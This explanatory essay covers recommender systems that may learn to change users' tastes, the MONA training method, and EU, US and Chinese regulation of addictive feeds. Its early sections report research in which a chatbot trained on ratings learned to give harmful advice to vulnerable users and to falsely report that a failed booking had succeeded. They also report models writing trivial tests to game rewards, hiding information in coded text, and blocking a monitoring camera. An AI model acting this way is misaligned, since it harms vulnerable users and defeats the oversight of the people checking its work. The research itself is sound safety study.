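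Before this training, the chatbot had behaved well in nearly all test situations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging simulated users to give in to harmful urges such as drug use, when those users rated such answers highly. When a booking system returned an error, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the user might not want the trip.

In one experiment, only 2% of users responded well to harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize them from hints about their character, such as being gullible or dependent, and gave everyone else appropriate answers. An invented example shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose a good answer gets a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while a harmful answer gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. Giving everyone good answers produces an average approval of 69.2%, and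 giving everyone harmful answers produces 11.6%. Giving harmful answers only to the vulnerable 2% raises approval to 70.4%, a small improvement that a firm might not investigate.

The conversations in these experiments lasted only one or two turns, so they are not evidence about long horizons. The chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses that people already had. The exception was a set of two-turn conversations in which users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Williams and colleagues assumed that people who went ahead would enjoy it at first and give better ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made people more likely to go ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but as in the recommender examples, the system changes the user first and collects the reward afterwards.

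Mixing safety examples into the training improved the chatbot's results on safety tests but removed little of the harmful behavior. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, released a few months later, was also trained on user ratings, though nobody has shown that it singled out vulnerable people.

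### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

A completely myopic recommender would give up the benefits of foresight, such as keeping creators whom users will want later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of them. Their method trains a system to maximize only the reward for its current action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later:

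$$r_{\text{MONA}}=r^{I}+r^{A}$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer can be a person, a set of written rules or another model. The system can still learn a long-term strategy, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

On a video service, reviewers might rate whether a clip is likely to leave someone with interests they would be glad to have. The recommender would add this rating to the expected engagement with the clip. It could still show an unfamiliar kind of music that reviewers thought a listener would come to love. The reward for showing three feud clips would not include any later viewing they led to, so training would not teach the recommender that they have this effect.

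Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings, none of which involved a recommender. In one, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The new method led to lower measured reward but much better code. In the other two settings, the method prevented a language model from hiding an applicant's nationality in coded text when assessing loans, and a simple simulated agent from blocking a camera that monitored it.

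The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. When it did in their experiments, the system could learn the unwanted strategies again. In the feud clip example, if the service replaced its reviewers with a model of future engagement trained on past results, that model would eventually give a new user's first clip an approval of 61.7 and a documentary 45. Adding the immediate 2 points for the clip and 5 for the documentary gives 63.7 and 50, so the service would choose the clip, as it did after repeated retraining. Firms may find this replacement tempting because outcome data cost less than reviewers.

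The method sacrifices some performance because it keeps a system from learning excellent strategies that overseers can't understand, along with harmful ones. The standard example of an excellent one is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of the day because they thought the risks were still too limited to justify the loss. The method also doesn't prevent a single harmful action that earns a high reward, such as a flattering answer, and the system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

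Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a different compromise for recommenders that serve several parties. The part of the system that represents users would be myopic, while the parts that represent creators and others could optimize over a long horizon. This might protect creators without giving the users' part an incentive to change users. But a creator's future audience also depends on what users come to like, so a long horizon for creators could bring back that incentive.

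### How likely is this on real platforms?

All the studies above that show a system learning to change its users are simulations, and long-horizon learning is much harder on a real platform. A recommender would have to detect that a few items shown weeks ago changed what someone clicks on today, amid thousands of other influences. ShareChat's researchers found even retention too noisy to use as a reward, and a gradual change in taste might be harder still to detect. An incentive to change users can therefore exist without any system learning to act on it. Such learning could become easier as firms collect more data and build better models of their users.

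Even if a system did change people's tastes, this would be difficult to prove. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that outside researchers usually need a platform's permission to study its effects, and that platforms have little reason to allow research that might embarrass them. Users' own reports may be unreliable, because people may not know how a feed has influenced them, and being asked may prompt them to say that it has. Tastes also change for other reasons, so a change in someone's tastes from one year to the next doesn't show what the recommender did.

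A platform could learn more by randomly assigning users to a myopic or a long-horizon ranking for a year and then showing both groups the same items, as Google did to measure ads blindness. If the groups chose differently, the rankings must have changed their tastes. Surveys before and after could also show whether users were glad of the change. The trial of alternative feeds that slightly reduced political hostility suggests that rankings can alter attitudes. But people designed those feeds, so the trial doesn't show whether a system would learn to alter attitudes by itself.

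### Which changes are legitimate?

Many people want a recommender to change them. Someone may use a music service to discover styles they don't yet enjoy, or a learning app to become interested in mathematics. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but if it does, she will feel energetic and be glad that it did. The numbers in this example are the same as in Bob's, so a formula that uses only these numbers can't both leave Bob alone and get Diana to exercise.

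The obvious standards all have drawbacks. If a system evaluates everything by a person's original tastes, it may prevent them from ever changing their mind. It may even make them miserable, as with a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. Using the tastes people would have developed without the system avoids some of these problems, but gives the system no credit for helping them develop better ones.

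A more cautious standard allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer that influence to the system doing nothing. Someone who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher passes this test because all their possible selves agree that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Bob and Diana don't pass, so the system has to leave both alone, which benefits Bob but leaves Diana on the sofa.

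Carroll, Chan and colleagues also consider whether influence is covert, meaning that people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. People need to know that someone is trying to persuade them before they can resist, refuse or consent. This helps to separate Diana from Bob, since someone who signs up for a personal trainer has usually agreed to some unwelcome nudging, and Bob never asked to become a conspiracy theorist. A recommender could likewise tell listeners that it plans to introduce them to jazz over the next month and let them decline. Disclosing the plan only in terms of service that nobody reads would not give them that choice.

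## Do laws and penalties change the calculation?

A platform that gains by changing its users' tastes has little reason to ask their permission, but a government can require it to. In Herlihy and colleagues' argument, regulation limits which strategies the designer can choose and discourages it from choosing harmful ones. A law-abiding designer can't choose a strategy that the law has ruled out, but any designer can still choose one that carries a fine by paying it.

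### Bans, fines and delay

EU law forbids online platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will respond to. A platform that obeys doesn't show these advertisements, however heavily its objective weights revenue. The ban takes priority over every term in the weighted sum, as a guaranteed minimum does. A fine only subtracts an amount from the sum, so the designer goes ahead with a penalized practice if the gain is larger than the fine.

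Governments usually enforce bans with fines, so a ban may also be just a price to a firm willing to break the law. A ban comes closer to removing the option when an authority can suspend the service or fine the firm for each further day it disobeys.

The economist Gary Becker analyzed lawbreaking in these terms in 1968. Suppose a harmful practice earns a firm *g* per quarter until an authority decides the case after *n* quarters. With probability *p*, the authority then imposes a fine *F*. If the firm's quarterly discount factor is *d*, the practice is unprofitable when

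$$g\,\frac{1-d^n}{1-d}<p\,d^n F$$

The left side is the gain made before the decision, and the right side is the expected fine. Take a practice that earns €10 million a quarter, with a 40% chance of a €500 million fine. In millions of euros, as the firm values them at the start:

| Time until the decision | Gain, *d* = 0.99 | Expected fine, *d* = 0.99 | Gain, *d* = 0.90 | Expected fine, *d* = 0.90 |
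|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39 | 192 | 34 | 131 |
| 3 years | 114 | 177 | 72 | 56 |
| 6 years | 214 | 157 | 92 | 16 |

If the decision takes one year, neither firm finds the practice worthwhile. If it takes three, only the impatient firm does, and if it takes six, both do. With a longer delay, a firm collects the gain for longer and pays the fine later.

Slow enforcement therefore deters impatient firms least, because a firm that ignores the future visits it will lose is also likely to ignore a fine several years away. Managers who expect to leave before the decision are likely to ignore it too. This is awkward for Herlihy and colleagues, who rely on both patience and regulation, because the law is weakest when firms are impatient and users most need its protection.

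### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has its strictest rules for very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them. Four of the duties bear directly on recommender systems:

1. Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them. They don't have to publish the numerical weights.
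2. Very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. The profiled version can remain the default.
3. They must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, under Article 34. These include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and the assessment must consider how the design of the recommender contributes.
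4. They must reduce those risks by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, under Article 35, which can include changing the recommender.

The first two duties help the few people who read the terms or change their settings. The last two apply to everyone's feed, but the law doesn't specify which measures they require.

The maximum fine is 6% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, this could exceed $12 billion, as Hajdari reports in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a firm comply with a decision. On Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, that would be up to about $28 million a day.

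Because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, it can be large compared with what a firm gains in Europe. Suppose a practice earns Meta an extra $1 billion a year in Europe, and the firm expects a one-in-three chance of the maximum fine, $12 billion, after three years. With a quarterly discount factor of 0.99, the gain is worth $2.8 billion and the expected fine $3.5 billion, so the firm should refuse. With a factor of 0.90, the gain is worth $1.8 billion and the expected fine $1.1 billion, so the fine does not deter the firm.

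Actual fines have been much smaller. According to Hajdari, the first two under the DSA were €120 million for X in December 2025 and €200 million for the online retailer Temu in May 2026. The fine for X concerned its verification badges, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, so it did not test the rules on harmful feeds. A €200 million fine would be less than ten hours of Meta's 2025 revenue. The Commission has to consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted, so Meta's fine could be larger, but a firm now has little reason to assume it would be the maximum.

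### TikTok in February and Meta in July

The first case about addictive design concerned TikTok, the short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. About 170 million people in the EU use it, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). On 6 February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA with features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender.

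In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission faults TikTok's risk assessment for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. It also describes TikTok's time-management tools as easy to dismiss. The Commission wanted TikTok to gradually disable infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

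TikTok told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them by every available means (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

On 10 July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026), Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how formats such as reels could lead to compulsive use. Meta's default time limits for teenagers did not meaningfully reduce use because people could dismiss them, and parental controls worked only if parents had the time and skill to use them.

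The Commission wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommenders "less engagement-oriented". People could still turn autoplay and infinite scroll back on. In the two-selves model, the default would let the deliberate self choose in advance, as with the time limits in the digital addiction experiment. But someone could also restore autoplay on impulse.

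A preliminary finding is a formal accusation. The company may inspect the Commission's files and answer in writing before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law. The company may also offer binding commitments to change its service, which can end the case without a fine.

### The demand to change TikTok's feed

The European Commission's third announcement, on 6 November 2026, covered the recommender itself in the most depth. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more TikTok recommends similar ones, even if they are about sadness, isolation or body image.

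Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. A video about what someone eats in a day may be harmless alone, but hundreds of them could harm a person who is anxious about their weight. A formula that scores each video separately doesn't account for this cumulative effect. The same problem can lead a music service to play a favorite song on repeat.

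The Commission found that TikTok's "dispersion" system, which is meant to break up runs of similar videos, was ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) explains that the algorithm gave more weight to watch time and interactions than to such requests.

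The Commission therefore wants TikTok to stop using watch time as a signal, which would mean giving it a weight of zero in the ranking formula, and to rely more on what users explicitly say they want. It also wants better controls and regular tests of the algorithm. Officials said they knew of no earlier enforcement action anywhere that had directly challenged engagement-based recommendation on a major social media platform.

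A drawback of this change would be that a platform's predictions of people's preferences may be noisy, because people rarely state them. Milli, Pierson and Garg's formula gives noisy signals less weight, but it gives no weight to a signal that doesn't favor the better item at all. Watch time may be such a signal for distressing videos if distressed people watch them for longer without benefiting.

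TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The Commission opened its proceedings against the company on 19 February 2024. By the time of this announcement, it had made five preliminary findings but had not issued a final decision or fine over addictive design or rabbit holes. Its case against Meta over addictive design was also still preliminary, and it was still investigating rabbit holes on Instagram and Facebook.

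Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) notes that the Commission took about 17 months to get from preliminary findings to a decision against X. At that pace, its decision on TikTok's rabbit holes would come in April 2028, more than four years after the proceedings began. When the case opened, a firm with a quarterly discount factor of 0.90 would have valued each euro of a fine imposed then at about 17 cents. The DSA permits interim measures when users face a risk of serious harm, and Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that the Commission can order them before a final decision.

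### Is the law clear enough?

In *Press-Release Governance*, Julian Morgan accepts that compulsive design is a serious problem but doubts that the Commission's demands would survive in court. An authority may punish a firm only under a rule clear enough that the firm could have known what it required. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention autoplay, infinite scroll or engagement optimization, and a firm that read them might not have realized it had to turn off autoplay.

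The Commission could have issued guidelines on addictive design after a public consultation, as it did for the protection of minors. Morgan expects the lack of guidelines to count against the Commission, and sees the findings partly as an opening offer in a negotiation. Meta might agree to redesign its services to avoid years of uncertainty, and the Commission would get the redesign without having to win the legal argument.

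Both possibilities affect the deterrence condition. If a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that a court will annul the fine in the earlier example, *p* falls from 40% to 20%. With a three-year delay, the expected fine for the patient firm then falls to €89 million, less than its gain of €114 million, so the patient firm also goes ahead. A negotiated change could stop the practice much sooner than a final judgment would. But firms that expect to negotiate may keep a profitable practice until the authority objects, because they can drop it then.

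One argument for a broadly worded law is that platforms can get around a narrow one. If the law banned only infinite scroll, a platform could divide its feed into pages and load the next one automatically. A general duty to reduce harm covers designs that lawmakers haven't thought of, but it leaves firms less certain about what they must do.

New EU rules may be more specific. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act of September 2026 would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. A platform could add a term for survey answers with a weight so small that it hardly ever changes the order of recommendations, so much would depend on the word "solely". The EU is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, writes that the act may require firms to give consumers effective controls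 for turning off autoplay and infinite scroll.

### A verdict and a settlement in the United States

American cases led to a damages award and settlements sooner, in 2026. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a woman aged 20. She blamed a childhood addiction to their services and other social media for making her mental health worse. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had settled before the trial for undisclosed amounts.

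The judge refused to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July. Meta earned $6 million about every 16 minutes in 2025, so the award alone would hardly affect its calculations. But thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and 2,000 awards of this size would come to $12 billion, about the same as Meta's maximum fine under the DSA.

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. The woman's lawyers therefore focused on design features such as autoplay. This approach suits complaints about autoplay better than complaints about recommendations, because the harm from a recommendation depends partly on other people's content.

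In August, Meta agreed to a much larger settlement with 47 states, which had accused it of deliberately designing features to addict children and hiding this from the public. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the amount at $17 billion, while *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) cites court records for a figure of up to $16.8 billion. The settlement ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, about a week after it began, without a jury finding that the accusations were true.

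Under the proposed terms, children would have a "hard cap" on daily use of Facebook and Instagram, with pauses during use, and would get no push notifications during weekday school hours. Meta also agreed to stronger age checks, better parental controls, limits on features such as "like" counts, and controls on material about eating disorders and self-harm. A hard cap addresses the weakness the Commission saw in Meta's existing limits, which teenagers could dismiss. But a cap only limits how long children use the feed and doesn't change how it ranks posts, so the videos they watch under the cap may still be compulsive.

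The $17 billion settlement equals about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue and is larger than the maximum DSA fine. It came five years after The Wall Street Journal's 2021 reports on Facebook's internal research and nearly three years after most of the states sued. Even if a manager in 2021 had known for certain that Meta would pay this amount, a quarterly discount factor of 0.90 would have reduced it to about $2 billion, and a factor of 0.99 to about $14 billion.

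TikTok also reached a settlement in Alabama. EU officials told Martin that the settlement did not go as deep into the recommendation system as their own case.

### State laws and free speech

Some American states have tried to regulate feeds directly. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, both of 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for minors. Broadly, these are feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user or their device. A platform needs a parent's consent to give a minor such a feed, but it can still show posts from accounts the minor follows, for instance in chronological order.

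These laws bar platforms from using certain feeds for minors, and they don't require anyone to prove that a particular feed caused harm. New York also allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. If a court counted each affected minor as one violation, the maximum penalty would grow with the number of minors, reaching $500 million for 100,000. But the laws also take away recommendations that benefit minors, whose chronological feeds can be full of dull or hostile posts, and they don't change adults' feeds.

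The main objection is based on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include large platforms, argues that ranking posts is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of articles, and that minors have a right to receive lawful speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that a platform can be engaging in expression when it curates posts according to its own standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to how users behave.

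In September 2025, a federal appeals court mostly refused to block California's law. It held that whether a personalized feed counts as a platform's own speech depends on the facts of each system, so NetChoice could not defeat the rule for all feeds at once. It did block a requirement to hide "like" counts from minors by default. The states obtained limits on "like" counts through their settlement, which shows that a settlement may include measures that a court would block in a statute.

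This reasoning could favor platforms that state more of their own values. A formula that ranks only by predicted clicks looks less like speech than one that also promotes reliable news or demotes hostility because the firm thinks it should. Designers who want constitutional protection may therefore have a reason to add editorial terms to the weighted sum, or to present their existing weights as editorial judgments.

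### China's rules

China regulates recommenders more directly than the EU or the United States do. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, forbid systems that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively. Providers must regularly review their models and results. They must let users easily turn off personalized recommendations or choose an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics. They must also let users select or delete the tags the system attaches to them.

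Another provision forbids unreasonable differences in prices or other trading terms based on people's habits and preferences. It covers some of the exploitation that personalized weights make possible, such as charging loyal customers more, but it might not cover showing users a worse selection of posts. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the authorities.

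The fines in these Chinese provisions run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to about $14,000, which is trivial for a large platform. The authorities can also order a firm to correct a practice and suspend updates to its service, without the years of litigation that a firm in the EU or United States can expect. The rules therefore rely much more on ruling out practices than on fines.

The rules also add the government's interests to the designer's objective. Recommenders must uphold "mainstream values" and actively spread "positive energy", so a system can comply while ranking material the state prefers above material that benefits the user. An authority with enough power to stop exploitation quickly can also use that power to influence what people believe. An outside observer would struggle to tell which purpose a particular ranking change served.

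### Requiring long-term user value

The laws so far mostly forbid a feature or require firms to reduce a risk. Another approach is to tell platforms what to optimize for. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes that recommenders should serve people's "deliberative, forward-looking" preferences, like those of the deliberate self in the two-selves model. Each platform could choose its own method.

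The Institute regards preferences stated through controls and settings as the most reliable evidence. Since only a fraction of users change their settings, a platform could also look at which accounts people follow, survey a sample of users, or predict other users' answers from those surveys. It could also invite a small group to consider in depth what the system should aim for, and apply their conclusions more widely. But engagement data alone would not be enough, and the platform would have to support its predictions with wishes that users had actually expressed.

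Long-term user value is different from long-term retention. If a law required firms to maximize retention, they could use compulsive features to comply, even if those features brought users back but left them worse off. The same features should violate a law that required firms to serve users' considered preferences.

To check compliance, the Institute suggests that outsiders survey users. If a meaningful number of people regret their time on a platform or report losing control over it, the design probably isn't serving their long-term preferences. Such surveys don't need to be very large. By the rule of thumb used for retention tests, detecting a fall in the share of regretful users from 20% to 15% takes about 1,000 people in each group, though detecting a fall to 19% takes about 25,000.

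Comparisons between platforms would be less reliable, because people who are already unhappy may choose different services. Surveys also miss harm that users do not notice. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Bob would not regret becoming a conspiracy theorist after the system had changed what he values. Asking people beforehand what they hope to get from a service, then comparing their answers with what they receive a year later, would catch some of these changes.

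A legal duty to provide long-term value might face the same objection as Article 35, since firms couldn't be sure how much regret was too much. Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty by setting the survey question, the sample and a threshold in advance. But once a firm knows the question, it has an incentive to improve the answers without providing more long-term value, such as by reminding people just before the survey how much they had enjoyed themselves.

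### Testing whether a feed has improved

The Commission's case shows that an authority can test a recommender without seeing its code. Officials said they had analyzed about 20,000 videos, with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained internal documents and data. They keep their detailed testing methods secret because a platform that knew them could behave well only during the test.

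TikTok's 2025 risk report, which Isola examines, shows how a firm can measure the wrong thing. It rates a broad category of "online engagement risks" as medium-high before the company's safeguards and medium after them. The rating covers several risks, so it reveals little about rabbit holes. TikTok supports the lower rating partly with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the dispersion system handles videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also judges tools for users by how many people adopt them, and the report leaves out how much repetition the dispersion system allows.

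Isola argues that the safeguards should be judged by whether they reduce how often, and for how long, people receive runs of videos that are harmful because they are repetitive. A platform could measure this with a randomized trial. Suppose that runs of ten or more videos about sadness appear in 4% of sessions without dispersion and 3% with it. Dispersion would then prevent a quarter of such runs. An authority could require a larger reduction, and could also require separate results for people who had already shown an interest in the subject, since an average over all users might hide a failure among the most vulnerable.

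TikTok has run a trial of this general kind. According to Martin, an internal review obtained by Bloomberg described a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old boy who killed himself in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The case raises the question of how long a firm may withhold a safeguard to measure its effect, especially from minors, though it doesn't establish what would have happened if he had received the changes.

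The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms exempt some users from design changes for a year or more and publish the combined results. This would help an authority detect slow effects, like those at Pandora. A platform could instead introduce an urgent safeguard in some regions a few weeks earlier than in others, so that everyone gets it soon and researchers still have a comparison.

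### Exploitation that remains lawful

The European and American cases concentrate on minors, compulsive use and mental health, so they do not cover much of the exploitation that earlier experiments measured. None of them concerned a practice like the plan to redistribute Pandora's advertisements, which would have left listeners worse off on average. An adult who stays on a social network only because everyone else is there also has no obvious claim, since the harm comes from other users' choices as well as the platform's design.

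The DSA could cover some wider harms, because its list of systemic risks includes damage to civic discourse and elections. A future case might concern a feed that makes people more hostile to political opponents. Regulators would find it difficult to show that the effect is serious enough and that the proposed remedy is proportionate. If an American government ordered a similar change, it would face a much stronger free-speech objection, particularly if it had to decide which political posts were divisive.

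Laws can also limit a practice without reducing total harm by much. A firm that must turn off autoplay may send more notifications instead, and teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram may move to another app. In 2019, China strictly limited how long minors could play online games. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analyzed records of more than 7 billion hours of play in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* and found no credible reduction in heavy gaming. Their data covered players of all ages, so they may have missed a reduction among minors, and video games are not recommenders. Still, the result suggests that a legal limit on use may not have its intended effect.

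The 2026 cases have so far produced mostly promises and demands. Meta's settlement could provide better evidence if its daily cap applies up to a fixed age. Researchers could then compare users just below that age with users just above it, before and after the change, and measure their time on other apps as well. If the younger group's total use fell and its members reported less regret, the cap would have helped them. If they moved to TikTok instead, the cap would have cut their time on Meta's apps without much benefit to them.
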